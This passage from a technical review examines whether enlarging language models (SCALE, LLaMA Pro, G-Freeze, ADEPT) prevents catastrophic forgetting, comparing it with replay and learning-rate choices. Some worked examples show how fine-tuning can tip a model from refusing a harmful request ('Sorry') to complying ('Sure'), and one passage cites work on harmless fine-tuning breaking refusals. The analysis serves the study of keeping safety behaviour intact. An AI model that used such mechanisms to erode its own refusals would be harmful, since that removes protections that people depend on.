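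The proof of Lee and colleagues' theorem requires only that each layer compute the old entries from the old entries alone. It does not depend on the weights that produce the new entries, so training can change them freely. If the old weights and the zero block stay frozen, the proof holds after any number of training steps. The theorem therefore guarantees persistent preservation, which a zero gate or a copied neuron cannot guarantee by itself.

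The proof covers only a simplified network, but its lack of attention and MLPs probably doesn't affect the result. Because of the zero blocks, old attention heads and old MLP neurons read only old entries, while new ones write only to new entries, so the same argument should hold with attention and MLPs included.

The lack of normalisation matters more, since an RMSNorm across the whole stream lets new entries affect old ones despite the zero block. If the old entries are 3 and 4 and there is one new entry, 5, the old ones are normalised to about 0.73 and 0.98. If training then moves the new entry to 10, they are normalised to 0.46 and 0.62. The next layer receives these smaller values for the old entries and adds a different update to the stream, which changes the old entries themselves from then on. *SPARKLING* (2026), a method for widening models during pretraining, aims only to keep the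 overall size of the normalised vector steady, so every old entry can still change.

Normalising the old entries separately would make the theorem hold. In a real Llama model, Lee and colleagues found that the old entries stayed nearly the same throughout training. But they measured this with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Uniform shrinkage would not have shown up, though any resulting changes in direction would have.

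The larger gap is between preserving the old entries and preserving the model's output, because the theorem does not limit what the new entries add to the logits. Suppose the base model gives "Sorry" a logit of 3 and "Sure" a logit of 2 in response to a harmful request, so "Sorry" is the more likely first word. If a new entry has the value 8, and training gives it an output weight of 0.2 for "Sure" and 0 for "Sorry", the logit for "Sure" rises to $2 + 8 \times 0.2 = 3.6$. The model is now more likely to comply, even though the old entries have not changed. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the most protective version of SCALE lost about three points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on Korean text.

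### How drift depends on the protected layers

Strict separation also limits learning, because the old part of the network can't use anything the new part computes. Lee and colleagues therefore tried keeping the zero block frozen in the lower layers while training it in the upper ones. For a network of $L$ layers whose lowest $p$ are protected, they give this bound on how far the final hidden state can drift:

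$$\text{drift} \le (L-p)\,\epsilon\,(1+\delta_u)^{L-1}\left(\frac{1+\delta_p}{1+\delta_u}\right)^{p}\lVert X_0\rVert$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change to any layer's weights, $\delta_p$ and $\delta_u$ are upper limits on the size of the weights in protected and unprotected layers, and $\lVert X_0\rVert$ is the length of the network's input vector. Lee and colleagues assume that $\delta_p$ is smaller than $\delta_u$. The powers appear because a change in one layer passes through every layer above it, and each can amplify the change.

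Suppose there are 16 layers, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\delta_p = 0.1$ and $\delta_u = 0.2$. If 15 layers are protected, the bound is about 0.04 times the length of the input vector. It rises to 0.61 times that length with eight protected layers and to 2.5 times with none.

Lee and colleagues conclude that forgetting increases exponentially as they protect fewer layers. Their proof shows this only for an upper bound on drift, and the drift itself could stay far below that bound. The bound can also grow fairly slowly. In this example, going from eight protected layers to none multiplies it by four, and a factor of two comes from having twice as many unprotected layers. The experiments support the conclusion better, since perplexity on the old language rose steeply as Lee and colleagues protected fewer layers.

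The derivation keeps only first-order terms, so it ignores the combined effect of changes in several layers and suits small updates better than months of training. It also omits all updates in the protected layers, even though the weights that produce the new entries train there too. The bound is therefore zero when every layer is protected, which can't be right for the new entries, so at best the bound describes the old ones.

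### Capacity is not retention

Lok's theorems concern how much capacity a model gains when it is enlarged. The functional Jacobian is a table with one column per weight, showing how every output on a fixed set of texts changes when that weight is changed very slightly. Many columns may be redundant, because changing one weight has the same effect as some combination of changes to others. The table's rank is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can change the outputs.

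The doubled toy network has four weights. Both neurons have the value 6 when the input is 2 and 12 when the input is 4, so raising either output weight moves the second output twice as far as the first. Raising either input weight moves the two outputs in the same ratio, so all four columns point in the same direction and the rank is 1.

Now suppose a developer adds $K$ layers with gates at zero. Only the $K$ gates can affect the outputs at first, so the rank can rise by at most $K$. Lok proves that it rises by exactly $K$,

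$$\mathrm{rank}(J_{\text{grown}}) = \mathrm{rank}(J_{\text{old}}) + K$$

provided that changes to the gates move the outputs in ways that are independent of one another and of anything that changes to the old weights could achieve. Lok calls this condition transversality. If it fails, growth adds fewer than $K$ directions. Lok's model gained 36 directions, one for each gate.

Lok could not check the condition fully, because the complete Jacobian would have about $10^{16}$ entries. Lok instead compared the gates with samples of up to 1,024 random directions in the old parameter space, which makes the condition plausible but does not establish it. The result also applies only to gates. Lok reports that layers with zero output weights add no directions at the start, but this is because the measurement still tracks the effect of a gate, and scaling a layer that outputs zero changes nothing. Changing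 the output weights themselves can already change the model's outputs.

A second theorem explains why this capacity doesn't protect behaviour. Lok proves that wherever the rank is constant and above zero, some models with the same rank compute different functions. The simplest case is a model that multiplies its input $x$ by one weight $\theta$. For an input of 2, increasing $\theta$ by a small amount always moves the output by twice that amount, so the rank is 1 for every $\theta$. But the output is 3 when $\theta = 1.5$ and −100 when $\theta = -50$. Rank describes how many ways the outputs can change, but not what they are. A model that refuses a request can therefore have the same rank as one that answers it, and in Lok's experiments the added rank stayed at 36 even after severe forgetting.

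### A bound on forgetting itself

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, offer a bound on forgetting for depth growth. Their method copies the layers that matter least for general text, sets the copies' output matrices to zero, and trains the copies on a specialised subject such as medicine. They define a layer's importance, $\Delta_\ell$, as the rise in loss on general text when they skip that layer. If $S$ is the set of $k$ layers they copy, their theorem is

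$$\text{forgetting} \le C\sum_{\ell \in S}\Delta_\ell + O(k\,d^2)$$

where forgetting means the rise in general loss after training, $d$ is the largest change to any trained layer's weights, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, among other things. Copying four layers with an importance of 0.02 each would make the main term a tenth of what it would be for four layers with an importance of 0.2.

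The proofs assume that layers act independently of one another, that training uses plain gradient descent, that the loss changes smoothly and at a limited rate as predictions change, and that the weights move so little that the outputs change in proportion to them. The paper justifies the last assumption on the ground that only a few new parameters train and the model starts from a good solution, but acknowledges that all four are idealisations. The last is hardest to accept for long training, when $d$ may no longer be small. The paper gives no numerical value for $C$, so readers cannot compare the bound with the measured forgetting.

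One step of the proof looks weak even if the assumptions hold. Zhang and colleagues use the effect of removing a layer to bound the effect of training it. Removing a layer only takes away what it already does, but training can make it do something new. A layer that contributes almost nothing to general text could still learn to write something disruptive into the stream.

A newly added layer outputs zero, so skipping it changes nothing and its importance is zero. The main term of the bound would then be zero too, no matter how much harm the training did. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by treating the old layer and its copy as one unit with the old layer's importance. This is a sensible rule of thumb for choosing which layers to copy, and in their experiments it worked better than spacing the copies evenly, but the proof doesn't show that the grown model will forget little. Zhang and colleagues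 also write that adding layers can hardly prevent drift entirely during long pretraining.

Based on a similar calculation, they use lower learning rates for the parts of each new layer that matter more for general text. They multiply the base rate by $2(1 - I)$, where $I$ is a part's importance on a scale from 0 to 1, so parts with importances of 0.2 and 0.6 learn at 1.6 and 0.8 times the base rate. This slows but doesn't stop the changes most likely to cause forgetting.

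All the constructions in the table below initially produce the same outputs as the base model, though SCALE does so only if the output weights for its new entries start at zero.

| Construction | Frozen | Guaranteed during later training | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any function-preserving growth, training everything | Nothing | Nothing | Old outputs, or recovery by deletion |
| New layers among the old ones | All old weights | Old layers below the lowest new layer compute the same values; deleting the new layers restores the base model | Inputs to the other old layers; outputs |
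| New layers after the old stack | All old weights | The old stack computes the same values; deleting the new layers restores the base model | Outputs |
| Copied neurons, training only the copies (G-Freeze) | All old weights, after rescaling | Deleting the copies and undoing the rescaling restores the base model | The half of each enlarged MLP's output that the copies supply; final outputs |
| Copied neurons, training all of $W_1$ (G-Train) | $W_2$ and the weights outside the enlarged MLPs | The frozen weights keep their values | Outputs, or recovery by deletion |
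| Wider stream with a zero block (SCALE) | All old weights and the zero block | Old entries stay the same if normalisation treats them separately; deleting the new entries restores the base model | The new entries' contribution to the logits |
| Adapters that run only on a new kind of input | All old weights | Outputs stay exactly the same for every other input | Outputs for inputs that activate an adapter |

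## Forgetting in models whose size stays fixed

To judge whether enlarging a model protects its old behaviour, an experimenter needs to know how much the same model would have forgotten at its original size. After further training, a fixed-size model may score no better than chance on a test of what it learned earlier, or it may show no measurable loss. The result depends largely on the learning rate, the new data and whether the developer mixes in old data.

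### Measuring forgetting over a sequence of tasks

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, took models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on five writing tasks in a row. The models learned to simplify text, reply with empathy, write the question that a passage answers, explain how two sentences relate, and write headlines. After each task, Luo and colleagues tested abilities they were not training: general knowledge (with MMLU), reasoning and reading comprehension. The models are old now, but later work still borrows the formula for forgetting:

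$$FG = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{R_0^e - R_m^e}{R_0^e} \times 100\%$$

$E$ is a set of tests, $N$ is the number of new tasks, $R_0^e$ is the score on test $e$ before any new training, and $R_m^e$ is the score after the $m$-th task. Suppose a model scores 40 on a single test, then 36, 32 and 28 after three new tasks. It has lost 10%, 20% and 30% of its original score, so FG is 20%. Because the formula averages over all stages, a model that loses most of its score early has a higher FG than one that loses it late, even if they finish with the same score.

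For BLOOMZ, the model family that Luo and colleagues studied at the most sizes, the results were:

| Parameters | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | FG, knowledge | FG, reasoning | FG, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 | 23.8 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 18.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 | 24.5 | 10.7 | 6.5 | 24.3 |
| 3 billion | 30.0 | 24.3 | 14.6 | 11.1 | 27.6 |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 13.6 | 26.8 |

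Luo and colleagues concluded that forgetting gets worse as models get larger. Only the knowledge column rises with each increase in model size, and it is the weakest evidence of the three. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and all four models finished close to that. The largest model had more to lose because it started eight points above chance, compared with two for the smallest. Luo and colleagues also mention this explanation.

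The reasoning scores are more informative because the models' final scores differed. The largest model's score fell from 59.2 to 49.2, and the smallest model's fell from 47.4 to 42.0. The largest model lost more points but still finished above the smallest model's starting score.

Size was also not the biggest influence on forgetting. LLaMA-7b and BLOOM-7.1b are about the same size, but their FG values for knowledge were 34.6 and 13.5, a wider gap than between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models. Alpaca, which is LLaMA-7b fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, had an FG of 18.1.

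### Why studies of size disagree

Other experiments showed the opposite trend. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2022), Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer taught image classifiers to tell five kinds of picture apart, then five other kinds. A pretrained transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% accuracy on the original five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) also reports that wider networks forget much less.

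Ramasesh and colleagues tested whether pretrained models forget less only because they start out better. They stopped the first stage of fine-tuning early for pretrained networks, so that their accuracy matched that of networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot less. Among networks without pretraining, size had no clear effect on forgetting. Pretrained networks may forget less because they represent different kinds of picture more separately, so changing one representation disturbs the others less. On a measure of overlap where 0 means fully separate, a pretrained network scored 0.47 and a network of the same design without pretraining scored 0.91 after learning the first task.

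These were mostly image models. Ramasesh and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a preliminary test on language models, but forgetting did not fall with size at the same rate.

More recent work suggests that forgetting depends on spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. They pretrained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, far more text than it could absorb, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size that had seen only 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English.

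They also compared models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, and fine-tuned each until it reached the same loss on the new data. The larger models forgot less, but they had also been pretrained on less text, because a larger model needs less to reach a given loss. Developers usually train their larger models on at least as much text as their smaller ones, so the advantage could shrink in practice.

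Marek and colleagues found that longer pretraining made forgetting worse, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues found that it reduced forgetting. Their results probably differ because they measured forgetting of different things. Ramasesh and colleagues tracked a small classification task learned after pretraining, and better pretrained features make such a task easier to retain. Marek and colleagues tracked the pretraining text itself, in a model with no spare capacity.

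*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites a finding that lengthening the later training can eliminate the benefit of size, and identifies feature learning (how far training changes a network's internal representations) as a key factor.

Which of two sizes of the same model forgets more can depend on the training tasks. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2's chat model on several task sequences. After a series of classification tasks, the smaller model's average score on four general tests had dropped by 4.5 points, while the larger model's had risen by 2.4. After a series of text-generation tasks, the smaller model's score had dropped by 3.4 points and the larger model's by 5.1. I doubt that any simple rule about size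 can account for these results.

### Scores that collapse while the knowledge remains

These experiments all measure test scores, and the first section gave examples of scores recovering faster than a model could have relearned the material. Zheng and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish knowledge a model has lost from knowledge it no longer uses. They invented 200,000 people with six facts each, such as a birthday and an employer. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. They then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people, whose facts it had to learn at the same time.

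In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To see whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from throughout training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The copies from the first 150 steps still scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end scored 96%.

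This is better evidence than restoring refusals with ten examples. A model can't learn one person's birthday by training on someone else's, so the facts in the second half must have stayed in the weights.

Zheng and colleagues say the model lost its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply what it knows to the task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests these steps were undoing that training. Later steps moved the weights in very different directions, especially in the lower layers.

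They therefore tried freezing the lower layers and the token embeddings. When they froze seven layers and stopped training once the model answered 99% of the new questions correctly, it answered 44% of the old questions correctly, compared with 11% after ordinary fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that seem important for the old task, gave only 13%. Mixing in 20% of the old questions gave 77%.

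The theoretical argument for freezing uses much the same bound on drift as Lee and colleagues' argument for SCALE. In practice, 44% is still far below the 96% the model could recover, so most of the hidden facts stayed hidden.

Freezing layers can also hinder learning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to learn new facts in a sequence of ten knowledge-editing tasks. Its final success rate was 62% without freezing, 71% when one layer was frozen after the first task, and 51% when six layers were frozen throughout.

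### What hides the old facts

Zheng and colleagues located the damage but did not fully explain it. In October 2026, Palit and colleagues proposed a mechanism, using invented biographies so that they could control the answers. They split the possible answers to each question, such as a list of cities, into two halves. Among the people the model learned about earlier, one group had answers from the first half and another had answers from the second. The people it learned about later all had answers from the second half.

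Fine-tuning on the new people moved the model's internal vectors for all the old facts in the same direction, towards second-half answers. Suppose the correct answer for a person the model learned about earlier is Boston, with a logit of 5. Chicago, also in the first half, has 2, and Denver, in the second half, has 3. If training adds 4 to every second-half city, Denver rises to 7 and the model gives the wrong answer. But Boston's logit is still 3 higher than Chicago's, so the model has kept the information that distinguishes this person from others.

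Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average logit change from the logits for each old fact. This removed the collapse and left only a slow decline. They attribute that decline to changes specific to each fact, which build up during training and do erase knowledge. When the new answers came from both halves, the old facts did not go through a collapse and recovery, but the slow loss still affected both groups.

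The collapse can reverse because normalisation fixes the length of each vector. A large shared shift therefore shrinks the part of the vector that identifies an individual fact. This does no harm until the model starts to learn individual answers about the new people. The shift then interferes with that learning, and further training reduces the shift for both new and old facts.

OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model, behaved partly as predicted. After fine-tuning on text about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, recovered and then eroded. After fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. Palit and colleagues think this is because the type of product is a clue to the type of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful. Removing the largest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both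 cases, while removing a random direction had no effect.

They see their shared shift as one possible form of what Zheng and colleagues call lost task alignment. They mainly add that knowledge can be both hidden and truly erased in the same run, at different speeds. An experimenter who stops as soon as recall returns could therefore miss the erasure. They studied only one pretrained model, though, and their two kinds of new facts differed in other ways too.

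### When the model activates the wrong task

Jiang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by examining function vectors, which are compact representations of tasks inside the model. To find the vector for a task such as giving antonyms, they show the model prompts with several worked examples and record the average output of each attention head (each attention layer has many heads working in parallel). They then give the model examples with shuffled answers, which normally cause it to answer wrongly, and insert the recorded outputs one head at a time. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads that do most to restore the right answer.

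In simplified form, if $\theta$ is the task that the model activates for an input $x$, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid x, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid x)$$

Suppose a model answers quiz questions correctly 90% of the time when it activates question answering, and 10% of the time when it activates headline writing instead. If it activates question answering for 95% of the questions, it gets 86% right. If training on headlines then cuts that share to 20%, accuracy falls to 26%, even though the model still gets 90% right when it activates question answering. Jiang and colleagues argue that most forgetting in large language models happens this way, because training changes which ability the model activates, $P(\theta \mid x)$, much more than how it responds once that ability is active, $P(y \mid x, \theta)$.

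In their experiments, scores tended to fall as a task's function vector moved away from its original value, and to recover as it moved back. Adding the original function vector for HellaSwag, a test of commonsense prediction, raised the fine-tuned model's score by 7.3 points on average. Each figure for adding the vector comes from the best of five layers, so it somewhat overstates the effect. Subtracting the vector for the most recent training task raised one score from 39.5 to 49.1.

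One of their less prominent results seems to me just as persuasive. Before training on the classification tasks, Llama-2-7b-chat scored about 58 on HellaSwag, whether or not it first saw five solved examples. After training, it scored 47 without the examples and 24 with them. A model that can score 47 has not lost the underlying ability, so the examples must have been prompting it to do something else.

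Jiang and colleagues then added two penalties during fine-tuning, one for changing the output of the heads that carry the function vector and one for departing from the predictions that the vector produces. In a later set of tests on the same classification tasks, the model's average score with solved examples fell from 54.4 before training to 27.7 without the penalties, but only to 53.2 with them. The penalties prevented nearly all the loss without enlarging the model or using old data, and the model also learned the new tasks slightly better.

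Guo and colleagues give a broadly similar account of refusals, in which harmless fine-tuning breaks the route from a representation to a refusal. But the work on function vectors and biographies does not show that a behaviour such as refusal follows the same pattern.

### Replay

The most direct way to keep old outputs is to train on them. In replay, the developer adds a second loss to the one for the new task:

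$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight training gives to the old behaviour. For the replay loss, Marek and colleagues compare ordinary next-word training on old text with a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy. If the copy gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 and "Sure" 0.2, the penalty is zero for a model with the same probabilities and $0.8\ln 4 - 0.2\ln 4 \approx 0.83$ for a model with the two swapped.

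Unlike freezing, replay penalises changes in the outputs themselves, at least on the text that it covers.

Developers often lack the original data, but a language model can write a substitute. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling its pretraining data, including the start of a clinical-trial report and some Python code. They then fine-tuned the model on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. When they applied the KL penalty on the text it had generated, the model kept nearly all its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

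The effect of replay depended on the loss. Next-word training on another model's pretraining data caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model also had to learn that unfamiliar text. The KL penalty worked with either source of text. In a separate test on mathematics, LoRA, which is often recommended as a gentle way to fine-tune, learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

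Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, taught Qwen3-4B to identify the stance that a text takes, and measured accuracy on four other tests kept out of the replay data. Plain fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on those tests by 4.3 points, and replaying one old task still lowered it by 4.0. Replaying four old tasks raised it by 0.9 points with real examples and by 1.1 with questions and answers that the model had written. The gain on the new task was nearly 28 points in every case.

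So replay can protect abilities it doesn't directly rehearse, if the replayed data is broad enough. Cho and colleagues also warn against relying on average accuracy. In one run, average accuracy across four tests rose by 0.05 points, but 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. A developer who cares about a particular set of refusals would want to know which ones changed.

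Replay can reduce learning of the new task if it displaces new data. When Cho and colleagues kept the total at 256 examples and used 59 of them for self-generated replay, the worst loss on an old test shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7, but the gain on the new medical task also shrank, from 1.2 points to 0.5.

Self-generated replay also failed in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment, where an older method of this kind reached only 19% on the old questions. Fewer than a fifth of the generated examples passed checks for format, duplication and accuracy. A sample of general text can represent English well enough, but it can't cover separate facts about 100,000 people, especially if the model gets many of them wrong. Rare behaviours may have the same problem. Documents that a chat model writes without a prompt probably contain few refusals of harmful requests, so a developer would have to prompt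 for those specifically.

The learning rate can matter as much as replay. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the stance task at five rates. At the lowest rate, the model gained 12 points on the task and kept 97% of the answers it had previously got right on the held-out tests. At 30 times that rate, it gained 10 points and kept 82%. At 100 times the lowest rate, it got worse at the task and kept only 33%. Palit and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) among the evidence that higher rates also cause more forgetting in continued pretraining.

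Training at a very low learning rate usually takes many more steps. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, replay removed much of this trade-off by allowing a high learning rate without the usual forgetting.

### The comparison that growth needs

Plain fine-tuning of a fixed-size model is a weak baseline for testing whether a grown model forgets less. Developers could reduce forgetting in the fixed-size model by lowering the learning rate or adding replay, without paying to run a larger model afterwards.

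Süalp and Rezaei (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth*, leave this comparison out. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the first three of Luo and colleagues' tasks, without replay. Each model had already been trained on about 300 billion tokens. One had started from random weights, and the other had started as a model a quarter as deep, whose developers stacked its layers after 10 billion tokens.

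The stacked model had a lower FG than the other model for reading comprehension (6.8 against 11.9) and reasoning (7.3 against 8.2). Knowledge scores rose slightly in both models but stayed near the 25% that guessing would give. The reading result comes from a single test, on which the stacked model finished at 33.7% and the other at 31.4%.

Replay might produce a gain as large as that 2.3-point difference. When Luo and colleagues mixed 10,000 general instructions into LLaMA-7b's training, its score on the humanities part of MMLU ended at 30%, compared with 26.8% without them. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the models and tests were different, but Süalp and Rezaei cannot rule out that mixing in a little general data would have helped the ordinary model more than stacking did. Their experiment also measures forgetting long after growth, not whether the small model's own behaviour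 survived the 300 billion tokens of training that followed stacking.

Adding parameters might give a saturated model the capacity that replay can't. When Marek and colleagues applied replay to their saturated 6-million-parameter model, they could only choose how much English to trade for Spanish, because the model had no room for both. Testing whether growth helps would require starting from a saturated model, giving both the grown and the fixed-size versions replay and a well-chosen learning rate, and comparing them once they had learned the new material equally well. Marek and colleagues varied size only by pretraining separate models, so their results don't show whether parameters added later would help as much as parameters present from the start.

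## Experiments that train only the added parameters

Four research groups have enlarged a pretrained model, frozen all or nearly all of its old weights, and trained the new ones on a new subject. In most tests, the enlarged model kept more of its old abilities than one given ordinary fine-tuning. But the two models usually differed in more than size. They often learned different amounts, and sometimes trained at very different learning rates or on different text.

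### General ability after training on code, mathematics and law

*LLAMA PRO* started this line of work in 2024. Its developers froze the 32 original layers of LLaMA2-7B and trained eight new ones, which had about a billion parameters in total, on roughly 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The training took about a week on 16 processors. The developers compared the result with CodeLLaMA-7B, a version of LLaMA2-7B in which all the weights were trained on 500 billion tokens.

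| Test | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA Pro | CodeLLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 53.1 | 54.1 | 39.9 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense prediction) | 78.6 | 77.9 | 60.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.9 | 47.9 | 31.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 38.8 | 39.0 | 37.8 |
| WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning) | 74.0 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Average of these five | 58.3 | 58.6 | 46.7 |
| HumanEval (Python problems) | 13.1 | 28.7 | 33.5 |
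| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 14.5 | 17.9 | 5.2 |

LLaMA Pro more than doubled its score on Python problems, and its average score on the general tests did not fall. CodeLLaMA's average fell by more than 11 points, but that model also trained on six times as much text, with a different mix of subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of growth.

Perplexity got slightly worse on two versions of LAMBADA, a set of story passages, rising from 3.39 to 3.46 and from 4.13 to 4.30. On code it improved, falling from 9.46 to 5.25. LLaMA Pro's answers to everyday questions from Alpaca also showed very little change from LLaMA2-7B, which ranked 92.6% of the tokens in those answers first and only 0.7% outside its top three.

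The training text probably helped, because about half of it consisted of scientific papers and web pages about mathematics, which contain a lot of ordinary English. LLaMA Pro therefore got some replay of its earlier training, even though its developers did not add any for that purpose.

*LLAMA PRO* also includes a better-controlled experiment. The developers trained several versions of LLaMA2-7B on 16.7 billion tokens of legal documents, then tested whether each could recognise unfair terms in online contracts.

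| Method | General average | MMLU | Unfair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3 | 46.9 | not reported |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.0 | 41.1 | 70.6 |
| LoRA | 58.2 | 44.3 | 65.3 |
| One new layer | 56.0 | 38.6 | 67.5 |
| Eight new layers, evenly spaced | 56.7 | 41.7 | 75.1 |
| Eight new layers at the top | 56.2 | 39.1 | 61.0 |
| Eight new layers at the bottom | 29.4 | 23.1 | 0.8 |

With eight evenly spaced new layers, the model learned more law than it did with full fine-tuning and lost half as much general ability on average. On MMLU, though, the two methods were nearly equal, and both lost more than five points. With LoRA, which had about as many trainable parameters as the eight new layers, the model kept almost all of its general ability but learned less law.

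The developers list a single maximum learning rate for these runs, 0.0002. This is 20 times the rate Lee and colleagues later used to train all the weights of a smaller model. Full fine-tuning might have lost less at a lower rate.

The developers then fine-tuned all 40 layers of LLaMA Pro on about a million instructions to make a chat model. The model's general scores held up fairly well, with MMLU rising to 52.6 and HellaSwag falling to 76.9. But this step changed the old weights, so deleting the new layers would no longer restore LLaMA2-7B.

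### Near-zero scores after ordinary fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues report a much larger gap between growth and fine-tuning. They doubled the width of the MLPs in Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google. For most tasks they used G-Freeze, which trains only the copied neurons. For mathematics they preferred G-Train, which trains all of $W_1$ but freezes $W_2$, where earlier research suggests models store facts. Enlarging every layer adds about 60% to the original model's parameter count.

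The model was trained separately on four tasks: English–French translation, science questions, mathematics problems, and entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its score on WinoGrande was used to measure what it retained. After ordinary fine-tuning on translation or entailment, that score fell almost to zero. With G-Freeze, the score barely changed, and the model learned these two tasks at least as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. On mathematics, the model learned less with G-Freeze than with G-Train. The results were similar for a version of Gemma with four times as many parameters.

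A score near zero is odd because each WinoGrande question has only two options, so a model that had lost its common sense but still picked one of them would score about 50%. To score near zero, it must either choose wrongly almost every time or give answers that aren't among the options. The second is much more likely here, since Adila and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches the right text exactly. After fine-tuning on entailment, for example, the model might answer every question with an entailment label.

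The collapse may therefore be another case of spurious forgetting. One way to check is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the two options, which is how Zhang and colleagues score their multiple-choice tests. A score well above 50% would show that the model had kept some of its common sense. A single test is also weak evidence for the claim that growth completely eliminates forgetting, since the model could have lost facts or skills that WinoGrande doesn't test.

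The learning rate may also have exaggerated the gap. Adila and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for every method, a hundred times the rate that Lee and colleagues used for full training of a model of about the same size. Cho and colleagues found that high rates tend to cause forgetting in fixed-size models. Despite training at the same high rate for the same number of steps, G-Freeze kept its WinoGrande score within about 2% no matter how many layers Adila and colleagues enlarged. It is unclear how much ordinary fine-tuning would have lost at a rate that suited it.

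Adila and colleagues also compared function vectors, the compact task representations that Jiang and colleagues studied, before and after training. After growth and training on entailment, the model's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the base model's, compared with 0.28 after ordinary fine-tuning. For translation, the similarities were 0.76 after growth and 0.58 after fine-tuning. Five of the ten attention heads that mattered most in the base model were still in the top ten after growth, compared with two or three after fine-tuning.

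These measurements fit the test scores, but they partly reflect what each method trains. A function vector is a sum of attention head outputs, and G-Freeze never changes the attention weights, so those outputs can change only if the heads' inputs do. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the attention weights. A fairer comparison would freeze the attention weights of a fixed-size model and train only its MLPs.

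Enlarging nine or ten layers worked as well as enlarging all of them, and roughly halved the number of trainable parameters. Adila and colleagues chose the layers that changed most in an initial run of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on mathematics changed nearly every layer substantially, which may be why the model kept improving on that task as they enlarged more layers. But under G-Train, enlarging more layers gradually lowered the model's WinoGrande score, presumably because it also meant training more of the old weights.

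### Learning Korean without any English

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 60 billion tokens of Korean web pages. They included no English text because it would have acted as replay and made retention easier. They compared their own method, SCALE, with LoRA, full training, a version of LLaMA Pro that grew from 16 layers to 20, and a fixed-size model whose three lowest layers and token embeddings stayed frozen. SCALE, LLaMA Pro and LoRA had about the same number of trainable parameters.

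SCALE has three versions. SCALE-Preserve keeps the zero block frozen in every layer. SCALE-Adapt trains it in all but the three lowest. SCALE-Route also trains it, but computes the old entries' logits both without its effect ($z_p$) and with it ($z_a$). It then compares the two for each token. Leaving out what the new entries add, the result is

$$z = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(z_p + z_a) & \text{if } \cos(z_p, z_a) > \tau \\ z_a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

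where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.9 and the preserved logits for "Sorry" and "Sure" are 3 and 2. If training has changed them to 2.6 and 2.2, the cosine similarity is 0.99, so the model averages the two sets and gets 2.8 and 2.1. "Sorry" is still the more likely word. If training has changed them to 1 and 4, the similarity is only 0.74, so the model uses the new logits and is more likely to begin with "Sure".

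SCALE-Route therefore stays close to the old output only where training has changed that output little. This suits learning a language, where a large change often means that the model has learned something useful. It would protect refusals poorly, because the model would follow the new training exactly where that training had reversed a refusal.

The table gives average scores on five English tests and three Korean ones.

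| Method | Learning rate | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.14 | 51.15 |
| Full training | 0.00001 | 42.79 | 57.21 |
| LoRA | 0.00001 | 42.59 | 57.25 |
| Lowest layers frozen | 0.00001 | 42.44 | 54.67 |
| LLaMA Pro | 0.0002 | 44.55 | 55.81 |
| SCALE-Preserve | 0.001 | 46.09 | 53.14 |
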